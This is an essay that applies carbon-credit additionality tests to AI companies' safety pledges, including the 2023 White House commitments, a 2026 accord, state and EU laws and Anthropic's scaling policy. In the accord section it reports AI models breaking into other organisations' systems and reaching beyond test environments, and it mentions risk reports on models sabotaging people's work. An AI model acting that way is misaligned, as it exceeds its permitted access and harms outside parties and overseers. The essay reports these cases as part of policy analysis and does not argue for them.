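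The renewable power methodology now has a strict common-practice test. Developers look at all the generating capacity added to the grid in the last three calendar years, and a project fails if its technology makes up more than 5 percent of it, or 10 percent in the least developed countries and small island states. The CDM's limit was 20 percent of comparable plants. If a grid gained 2,000 megawatts, of which 300 were onshore wind, wind's share would be 15 percent and a new onshore wind project would fail.

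Some weaknesses remain. The methodology requires developers to vary each major cost or source of income by at least 10 percent, much as the CDM did, but it doesn't require them to vary two at once, the change that lifted the invented wind farm above its benchmark.

### How the new baselines work

The baseline standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, dates from May 2025. A methodology can base its baseline on the best available technology that is affordable, on the average of the best performers (at most the top fifth), or on existing or past emissions. The first two are already demanding, so they need no further cut in the first year. A baseline drawn from existing or past emissions normally needs a first-year cut equal to the larger of these amounts:

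- the margin of statistical uncertainty in the baseline, at a confidence level of 95 percent
- 10 percent of the difference between the baseline and the project's expected emissions

The 10 percent applies to the expected reduction, not to business-as-usual emissions. If a factory would emit 1,000 tonnes a year and its project lowers this to 600, the expected reduction is 400 tonnes and the minimum cut is 40.

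After the first year, the cut has to grow by at least 1 percent of first-year baseline emissions each year. The Supervisory Body can grant exemptions, but only for baselines that use the best technology or the best performers. With B for the original baseline and A for the project's emissions, and assuming that statistical uncertainty is small, the highest baseline allowed in year n is:

B − 0.1 × (B − A) − 0.01 × B × (n − 1)

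Here are three invented factories that would each emit 1,000 tonnes a year without a project:

| | Project lowers emissions to 900 | Project lowers emissions to 600 | Project lowers emissions to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cut each year | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Credits in year 1 | 90 | 360 | 900 |
| Credits in year 5 | 50 | 320 | 860 |
| Credits in year 10 | 0 | 270 | 810 |
| Credits over ten years | 450 | 3,150 | 8,550 |
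| Credits as a share of real cuts | 45% | 79% | 86% |

The yearly cut depends on the size of the baseline, so it takes the largest share of credits from projects with small improvements. A factory with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes that saves a tenth of its emissions earns no credits by the tenth year, even if the saving is real and continues. If the margin of error in its baseline is 5 percent, the first cut is 50 tonnes instead of 10, and the credits run out in the sixth year.

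The standard also requires developers to compare the baseline with a cautious estimate of business as usual in each year of crediting and use the lower figure. Suppose cleaner equipment becomes so cheap that by year 5 the factory in the middle column would have emitted only 850 tonnes anyway. The cautious estimate is then 850 minus a tenth of the remaining 250-tonne reduction, or 825 tonnes. The factory earns 225 credits that year instead of 320, for a real cut of 250 tonnes. Under the old forest methods, the baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years. The check works only if the methodology requires the relevant data to be updated each year, but the standard allows some figures to stay fixed.

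None of this identifies free riders. If the factory in the middle column was always going to lower its emissions to 600 tonnes and nobody noticed, it still earns 3,150 credits over ten years, none of which represents an additional cut. But each additional factory now cuts more tonnes than it earns credits for, which offsets some of the free riders' credits. If 79 of 100 such factories are additional, together they cut 316,000 tonnes, while all 100 earn 315,000 credits. Cuts therefore roughly equal credits when about 21 percent of the factories are free riders. If half are free riders, credits exceed cuts by 115,000 tonnes.

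### The dispute over strictness

Martin Hession, who chaired the Supervisory Body in 2025, called the two standards "quite radical and different", according to Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025). As the headline indicates, the yearly cut drew demands for justification. Carbon Market Watch (2025) had the opposite worry, objecting ten days before the baseline standard took effect that the draft did not reflect all the rules countries had agreed for the mechanism.

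The cuts affect some projects much more than others. The invented wind farm loses a relatively small share of its credits because it emits nothing. With credits at €10 throughout its life, the minimum cuts lower its return from 8.6 percent under the CDM's rules to about 8.3 percent, still above the 8 percent benchmark. A factory that makes its boilers slightly more efficient loses a much larger share of its credits. This difference may be reasonable if the aim is to favour large changes, but it has little to do with which project needs the credits more.

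The standard lets methodologies make smaller cuts for early-stage technologies and for regions where people can't yet afford enough energy. Baselines drawn from past emissions must still meet the 1 percent minimum. A July 2026 draft of the next version of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* keeps both the 10 percent and 1 percent rules.

The common-practice limits may be easier to change. According to UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026), the Body adopted the renewable power methodology in July and immediately asked its experts to review the thresholds as they gain experience, including whether the limits should vary more between technologies and countries. At the same meeting, the Body sent back a draft methodology for efficient cooking, asking, among other things, why it used a threshold of 4.5 percent for households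 that already had a stove at least as efficient as the project's.

### The first methodology and the first credits

The Supervisory Body adopted its first methodology, for burning off or using landfill gas, in October 2025. This was a fairly safe choice because Cames and colleagues had judged landfill projects very likely to be additional. The Body also adopted a tool for investment analysis. Climate Focus and Perspectives Climate Research's *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* explains that these decisions allowed developers to submit new projects and to make the updates required of former CDM projects from January 2026.

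Former CDM projects reached the mechanism before new ones did. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2025) counts 19 requests to transfer, of which the Body had approved 14 by the end of October 2025. This was fewer than it had expected, and it left the mechanism short of money. Nobody had yet asked for credits. In July 2026 the market analyst Jain (2026), in *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline*, reported that approvals by host countries were still limiting the number of projects. (PACM, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, is another name for the Article 6.4 mechanism.)

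The first credits came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. The Body had not approved its own methodology for efficient cooking by July 2026, so the project presumably relied on older CDM rules, and its credits are a poor guide to how the new standards will work. Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026) describes a report by several campaign groups, which found that institutions controlled by the military government had helped carry out the project. The coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups asked the Body in October to suspend the credits and order an independent investigation. Their concerns included environmental integrity, verification and human rights.

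### Discounting credits

A regulator can also discount credits directly, by issuing less than one credit for each tonne a project claims. Suppose projects claim 100 tonnes of cuts, of which 50 are real. Issuing 100 credits would raise total emissions by 50 tonnes, but if the regulator issues only 50, the real cuts cover all of them. The regulator can do this without knowing which projects are free riders.

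The accounts balance only if the same projects still take part after the discount. At a price of €10 a credit, a 50 percent discount leaves a developer with €5 for each tonne it claims. If the additional projects all need €8 a tonne, they drop out. The free riders need no credit revenue, so they stay, claim their 50 tonnes and receive 25 credits, none of which represents a real cut. Emissions rise by 25 tonnes, compared with 50 without a discount and none if the scheme were closed.

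In general, if p is the price of a credit, d the discount and c what an additional project needs per tonne, the project stays only if:

p × (1 − d) ≥ c

If credits sell for €10 and a project needs €8 per tonne, the project can survive a discount of at most 20 percent. The price may also rise as credits become scarce. At €16, the additional projects would return and credits would again match real reductions. Buyers would then be paying €16 for each real tonne, with half going to free riders, and some would find cheaper ways to meet their targets.

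As with Bushnell's limits on the use of credits, additional projects leave first. But they don't all have the same costs, so they need not all leave together. Suppose free riders claim 500 tonnes, and additional projects offer 100 tonnes at each of five costs: €1, €2, €4, €6 and €8. The price stays at €10:

| Discount | Income per tonne claimed | Real cuts | Credits issued | Change in total emissions |
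|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10.00 | 500 | 1,000 | +500 |
| 25% | €7.50 | 400 | 675 | +275 |
| 50% | €5.00 | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| 75% | €2.50 | 200 | 175 | −25 |

Discounting limits the damage in this case, but a 50 percent discount is not enough, even though half the credits were false at the start. After the discount, only 300 of the 800 tonnes still on offer are real, or 37.5 percent. If the regulator raises the discount to 62.5 percent to match the false share, the €4 projects leave and the real share falls to 29 percent. The credits issued equal the real cuts at a discount of about 71 percent, but by then 300 of the original 500 tonnes of real cuts have been lost. Each lost tonne would have cost less than the €10 that buyers were willing to pay.

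A discount can also deter free riders if applying is expensive and the test rejects most of them. In the earlier example, applying cost €2 a tonne and a free rider had a 40 percent chance of approval, so it needed more than €5 per tonne claimed to expect a profit. A discount of just over 50 percent would deter it, while an additional project with a cost of €1 and an 80 percent chance of approval would still apply. Discounting therefore works better alongside a good test than as a replacement for one.

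### When a discount is fair

Discounting is easier to justify as a remedy for over-crediting than for free riders. Suppose an additional project claims 100 tonnes but cuts only 50. A 50 percent discount gives it 50 credits, which matches its actual cuts. At €10 each, those credits are worth €500. If the project costs €600, the developer will drop out, but its cuts would have cost €12 a tonne and buyers can find cheaper ones elsewhere. With free riders in the pool, the same discount also applies to an additional project that accurately claims 100 tonnes and costs €800. That project would earn only €500 and drop out, even though its cuts cost €8 a tonne, less than the €10 credit price.

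A single discount for all projects is also crude, because the share of real credits varies widely by project type. If a regulator issued credits for 16 percent of all claimed tonnes, close to the overall average that Probst and colleagues found, HFC-23 projects would lose most of the credits they deserved, while Chinese wind farms would still receive credits without making real cuts. Separate discounts for each type would be fairer. For a type with no real cuts, the right discount is 100 percent, which is the same as putting it on a negative list.

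Registries also make reductions for reasons other than an estimate of how many credits are false. Gold Standard's *Downward Adjustment Factor (DAF) Determination* provides default cuts to baselines for 2026 to 2030 and links them to each host country's long-term climate targets. The Article 6.4 registry cancels some credits so that trading lowers global emissions overall. Such reductions leave a margin for errors, but a country's climate target gives little indication of how many of its projects are free riders. To choose a discount that balances the accounts, a regulator still needs outside studies of what would have happened without the credits, and has to repeat them as projects leave. (A later section considers whether one could discount AI pledges.)

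## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI developers have twice made pledges to the White House that are specific enough to test for additionality. Seven companies signed the first set in July 2023, and six signed the second in September 2026. How much either set added depends on what each developer had already decided to do or would have done for its own reasons.

### The commitments of July 2023

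On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
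- encourage outsiders to look for flaws and report them
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail
- do research on the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed a similar list that September. The news report *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that a company that broke its word would face no punishment. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

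DeepLearning.AI and Slaughter and May both suspected at the time that the first seven were already doing much of this. Documents from before the signing mostly bear them out:

| Promise | Before 21 July 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 (March 2023). Meta had over 350 people attack Llama 2 (18 July 2023). | |
| Reports on models | OpenAI on GPT-4 (March 2023), Google on PaLM 2 (May 2023), Anthropic on Claude 2 (July 2023) | |
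| Research on risks | Anthropic published a large study of red-teaming (August 2022). OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling very capable AI (5 July 2023). | |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | OpenAI began paying for reports of security bugs (April 2023). | Google and Microsoft extended their own schemes to generative AI (October 2023). |
| Labels on AI-generated images | Google and Microsoft announced plans (May 2023). | Google released a watermark (August 2023). OpenAI added labels to its images (February 2024). |
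| Sharing information | | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (26 July 2023). |

Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so no company could already have been keeping them. But OpenAI had recruited 50 experts to test GPT-4, and it would very probably have done something similar for its successor without the pledge. Red-teaming, model reports and safety research look like things the leading developers already planned to do.

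The promise to encourage reports of flaws is a better candidate for additionality. OpenAI's bug bounty scheme was three months old when the company signed, but it paid only for ordinary security bugs and excluded prompts that got the model to behave unsafely. The promise covered unsafe behaviour too, so even OpenAI had to do something new to keep it.

The answer also depends on the baseline date. Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May 2023, eleven weeks before the signing. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 and launched its bug bounty scheme before that meeting. Google and Microsoft announced their labelling plans after it, when they may have known what the government wanted. If the baseline is the day of signing, those plans count as existing practice and the pledge gets no credit for them. If the baseline is early May, the talks may have prompted them.

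### What a compliance score leaves out

OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 commitments, with 83 percent against an average of 53 percent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 17 percent may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a broken promise, because the researchers could score only what companies had published, and companies seldom describe their defences against theft in public. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that were expensive to produce. Weight security may therefore be the promise with the lowest compliance score and one of the least additional, because companies would have protected their weights anyway.

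OpenAI's high score is equally hard to interpret. It had published a long report on GPT-4, recruited outside testers and set up a bug scheme before it signed, so it may have changed less than companies that scored far lower. Here are two invented companies, scored on the same indicators before and after a pledge:

| Company | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 80% | +2 points |
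| B | 15% | 50% | +35 points |

A compliance study reports only the post-pledge scores in the middle column and ranks company A first. Even the change in a company's score doesn't measure additionality by itself, because the score might have risen without the pledge. If a similar company that never signed went from 15 to 40 percent over the same period, the pledge can account for only about 10 points of company B's 35-point gain.

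Researchers could still produce the missing column for the real companies by applying Wang and colleagues' indicators to documents from before the talks. The difficulty is that companies often publish a practice long after they begin it. Five days after signing, Anthropic described how it had spent six months testing with biosecurity experts whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2023 Microsoft wrote that its AI red team had existed since 2018. A score based on earlier publications would miss some of this work, and the pledge would then get credit for practices that the companies had merely not written about. (They might have written about them because of the pledge, which would make the disclosure additional even if the testing was not.)

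### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also agreed to stop models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again, and an independent board committee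 would receive the results.

The text had no timetable, so officials and the companies met on 3 December to set one. The dates below come from the White House statement, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Promise in September | Step agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
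| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Some of these steps are smaller than the original promises. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and nobody has set a date for the auditor to finish. The companies will only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

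The Accord passes the legal-requirement test at the federal level because no federal law requires what the companies pledged, though some state laws overlap with it, as the next section explains. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers. If he was right, the companies were promising to continue what they were already doing.

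### Counting who already did it

Under the CDM's common-practice rule, a project fails if more than three comparable plants use the same technology and they make up more than 20 percent of all comparable plants. If the rule is applied to six companies, two are enough to exceed 20 percent, so the result depends on whether more than three meet the condition. A promise is therefore common practice if at least four of the six companies were already keeping it.

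The next table counts a company only if the company or an outside body it worked with had publicly described the practice before the Accord. The numbers are minimums because a company may have had a team or an auditor without announcing it.

| Practice | Companies with a public record of it | Number | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 5 | Yes |
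| Internal team working on model safety | Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI | 4 | Yes |
| Outside evaluators who test models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 | No |
| Outside review of the company's own controls | Anthropic | 1 | No |
| Independent board committee for safety | OpenAI | 1 | No |

Records of internal teams are the easiest to find. Nvidia introduced its AI red team in June 2023, OpenAI set up a team to prepare for catastrophic risks that October, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers published a summary of their work in 2024. Anthropic has had safety researchers since its first year. These four companies are enough for the promise to fail the additionality test. Meta and xAI also had people testing their models, though it is less clear that either had a standing team of the kind the Accord describes.

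METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and Google obtained assessments of Gemini 3 from several outside firms later that year. With Anthropic, three of the six companies had outside testing. That is far above 20 percent, but the carbon rule also requires more than three adopters before a practice counts as common, so the promise of outside testing passes. Cames and colleagues criticised this quirk in the rule. Meta paid outside contractors to attack Llama 2 in 2023. If they count as "evaluators", Meta is the fourth company, so outside testing was common practice and the promise fails.

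Testing a model is also different from checking a company's controls, which the signatories promised. An evaluator might find that a model can help with a cyberattack without learning whether the company would notice someone using it that way. Anthropic has the clearest record of having its controls reviewed. In January 2025 the audit firm Schellman certified its system for managing AI risks, and in October 2025 METR published a review of its report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. Other companies may hold similar certificates for parts of their business, but three more companies would need such a record before this became common practice.

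OpenAI's board has had an independent safety committee since September 2024. The other companies' boards have committees that oversee general risk, and an existing committee could take on the Accord's work with little extra effort. This promise passes the test mainly because few boards had a committee explicitly assigned to safety, so passing doesn't prove that the promise will change much.

The result also depends on whether earlier pledges count. The CDM leaves credited plants out of its comparison. Five of the six companies had signed the White House commitments in 2023, so leaving out companies with earlier pledges would leave only xAI, and no promise could ever be common practice. But counting all six would include practices that may exist only because of the 2023 talks. The dates help a little, because Anthropic's red-teaming and OpenAI's outside testing began before those talks, so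 it makes sense to count them.

### One promise, six different baselines

The common-practice rule produces the same result for every signatory, even though the companies started from different positions. Anthropic could probably meet the auditor deadline by extending an arrangement it already has. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips but also trains models, may have to find an auditor and decide for the first time what to show it. The same commitment in the Accord might therefore be additional for Nvidia but not for Anthropic.

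If four of the six already had a suitable auditor and the other two hired one only because of the Accord, the promise would count as common practice under the rule. No company would get credit, even though the promise changed what two of them did. This error is acceptable in carbon markets, because if several companies build wind farms without credits, the next one probably would too. The inference is weaker for AI safety, because an outside audit earns a developer no direct income. If four developers wanted one for their own reasons, that is only modest evidence that a fifth would have.

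A company that already has an auditor could still do something additional by letting it examine more. The Accord does not specify how much an auditor must examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories also did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic and would gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. For example, two developers could both hire an auditor by 31 December, but one might let its auditor inspect every model in training and publish the findings, while the other might ask a firm that helped design its controls to confirm that they exist.

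Whether the promise to stop models from breaking into other systems goes beyond common practice depends on how specifically it is described. Having "internal controls" looks like common practice, but three of the signatories evidently lacked controls that reliably prevent such break-ins. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

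That does not make the promise additional, because the companies had other reasons to fix the problem. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A developer facing such claims would want better controls even without an accord.

### What the companies had decided before the talks

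Applied to AI, the CDM's prior-consideration rule would exclude any safety measure that a company had announced or budgeted for before it knew about the pledge. Applying the rule requires a start date for the talks, which is unusually clear for the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

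Decisions that signatories made before about 21 September 2026 were therefore not responses to the Accord. These include the teams, tests and reviews in the table above, and some outside access to models. In June, Trump had signed an order that let developers voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of cyberattacks (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Welcoming an order is weaker evidence than signing a contract, but it suggests that all three expected more outside scrutiny months before the dinner.

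The speed of the drafting is another reason for doubt. Executives who agree on a text within days have little time to plan anything new, so they are likely to promise what they already do or can easily add. One of the companies also wrote the first draft. Developers of forest projects earned too many credits partly because they chose their own reference areas, and a company that drafts its own pledge can similarly choose promises it was already going to keep.

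A company might still have made a real decision between September and December. The auditor deadline came 93 days after the signing, but only 28 days after the meeting that set it. It would be difficult to choose an auditor, agree on what the auditor may see and sign a contract in 28 days. A company that meets the deadline either started soon after the Accord or already had an auditor in mind, and readers can't tell which from the announcement alone.

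Companies have documents that could settle this:

- the contract with the auditor, along with earlier drafts and invitations to bid
- the budget for the safety team, with the date on which someone approved it
- job advertisements for the team, which outsiders can often find in web archives
- minutes of the board meeting that created the committee

The first of these would be the most useful, because the auditor has its own copy and can confirm the date. Without a second copy, a company could backdate a document, as some CDM developers reportedly did. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public is also a good source, because a company can be sued for misleading investors and so has a reason to describe its existing controls accurately. The Article 6.4 rules similarly rely on the figures that a developer showed its bank.

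These documents can more easily show that a measure wasn't additional than that it was. If a company signed a contract for the measure in August 2026, the Accord didn't prompt it. A November contract could result from the Accord, the lawsuits or an existing plan that took until November. Telling these apart would require internal messages explaining why the company acted, and a company that knows outsiders will read such messages can write them with those readers in mind.

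Microsoft and Amazon offer a rough comparison. Stan reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the Accord, but neither company signed. If both companies hire outside auditors by early 2027, the signatories probably would have done so without the Accord. If neither does, the Accord looks more important, although two companies are a small sample and may have declined to sign because they didn't want an auditor.

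### The case for promising what you already do

Signatories can reply that a promise to continue an existing practice has value because companies often abandon voluntary practices. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new team for controlling very capable AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Meta split up its responsible AI team in November 2023. If a pledge makes such decisions less likely, it has an effect even if the company does nothing differently on the day it signs.

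The argument has the same form as the case for avoided-deforestation credits, in which a developer claims that a standing forest would otherwise disappear. Suppose a company already has a yearly outside audit and each year has a 20 percent chance of dropping it for good. On average, the company will complete 2.7 of the next five audits. If a pledge halves the yearly risk to 10 percent, the average rises to 3.7. The pledge has added one audit, and the other 2.7 would have happened anyway. A compliance study would credit all 3.7 to the pledge, while a test based only on existing practice would credit none.

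A pledge could plausibly lower that risk in two ways. First, breaking a public promise to the president would be more embarrassing for a company than quietly dropping an audit, because it would attract more attention. Second, a developer that delays a release to wait for its auditor loses less if its rivals have to wait too, which may be part of what Huang meant by saying that developers were "moving together as one". Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, and the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A law would make the measures much harder to drop.

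The benefit of a pledge to continue a practice depends on how likely the company was to abandon it otherwise. The company has an incentive to exaggerate this, just as forest developers exaggerated the threat to their trees. It would also have to make the awkward argument that, without the pledge, it might well have stopped checking whether its models were safe. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give priority to research on AI's risks, but ten months later it dissolved its team for that research. It moved some of the researchers to other teams and could say that it was still keeping its promise, because the commitment named no team, budget or amount of computing power. The December deadlines are more specific because they name a team and an auditor, but none of them requires a company to keep either one after January 2027.

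## Published safety frameworks and the laws that came after them

The White House pledges are brief, and no federal law backs them. Safety frameworks are more detailed, and set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, but California and the European Union now require much of their content, and New York will from January 2027. A promise that went beyond the law when a company made it may now only restate what the law requires.

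### How the frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and now works at Anthropic, called this approach "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower.

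At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, Google DeepMind only days earlier, so the promise to publish one was new for the other 13. Because 3 of the 16 companies (19 percent) had already published one, the promise would also have passed the CDM's common-practice test.

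Three sets of legal requirements followed:

| In force from | Law | Main requirements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish risk summaries for new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
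| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act (Mondaq, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed it. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models and order changes (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

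In California and New York, only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework, and only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same finding. By the legislators' own account, the leading companies were already publishing frameworks, so the laws mainly made the other large developers do the same and made it harder for any company to stop.

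### One framework, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. The next table compares its main promises with the requirements of SB 53, which are the most detailed now in force in the United States.

| Anthropic's promise | What SB 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a current policy online, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The same | Required |
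| Publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Risk summaries for every new frontier model | Required |
| Publish changes to the policy by the day they take effect | Publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons | Mostly required |
| Let all staff report breaches anonymously, without retaliation | Similar rights for staff who work on serious risks | Mostly required |
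| Publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months | A confidential summary to the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from internal use | Exceeds the law |
| Hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures | Nothing comparable | Exceeds the law |
| Get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model able to automate AI research | A description of how it uses outside assessors | Exceeds the law |
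| Keep safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 | A description of its safeguards, with no minimum strength | Exceeds the law |
| Delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | No duty to delay | Exceeds the law, but hard to check |
| "Strongly consider" a pause in other cases | | Too vague |
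| Make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguards | | Too vague |
| "Broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk | | Too vague |

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but specifies little about how strict the developer has to be on each. A promise about one of these subjects therefore tends to pass the legal-requirement test only if it commits the developer to how good the policy will be, rather than just to having one.

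California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Read literally, this makes every promise in the framework a legal requirement, so no promise could exceed the law. It makes more sense to compare each promise with the weakest framework the law would accept. The problem may not arise for Anthropic, which handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, according to a footnote in its policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable as part of the legal framework, although SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

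A company can promise more than the law requires and still be promising something it would have done anyway. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. According to its list of updates (Anthropic, 2026), it had published a report two weeks earlier on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, and had already committed to writing such reports for later models that were clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The new reports cover more risks, so the promise added something, but less than a comparison with the law suggests. In July Anthropic also promised to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a risk report, and noted that its previous report already did this.

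### The same promise in other places and years

These results are for a large developer in California in December 2026. In 2023, publishing a framework went beyond what any law required, and in California it still does for a company with revenue of $400 million.

Whether a promise goes beyond the law can depend on when it was made as much as where. A promise to report incidents within 72 hours goes beyond California's 15 days, but New York will require it from 1 January 2027. A developer that made this promise in early December 2026 would be ahead of the law by less than four weeks. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so any company making the promise after that knew the requirement was coming. The fairer baseline is probably the signed law, even before it takes effect.

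The EU's code may go further than either state law. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, according to a measure quoted by a commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic has signed the code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. A promise to hold back a dangerous model might therefore go beyond what the law requires in California but not in the EU. How strict the measure is depends on who decides which risks are acceptable, and its wording leaves at least the first decision to the developer.

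Promises can also become additional again. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. If a court or Congress overrode SB 53, the first four promises in the table would exceed American law again, even if Anthropic changed nothing.

### What version 3 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 dropped that commitment. It also turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued,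 the least careful developers would set the pace. The company kept its existing safeguards and added risk reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

Like other retreats from safety pledges, the change suggests that the original commitment went beyond what the company would have done for its own reasons. Karnofsky's account supports this. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models heavily to similar effect. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had severe consequences.

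But the commitment never produced a pause. Anyone who credited Anthropic for it in 2024 was crediting restraint that the company had not yet delivered and later decided not to promise. Carbon registries normally issue credits only after someone has verified the cuts, while an AI developer can gain goodwill as soon as it makes a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal, although he wishes the original policy had seemed less like a unilateral commitment.

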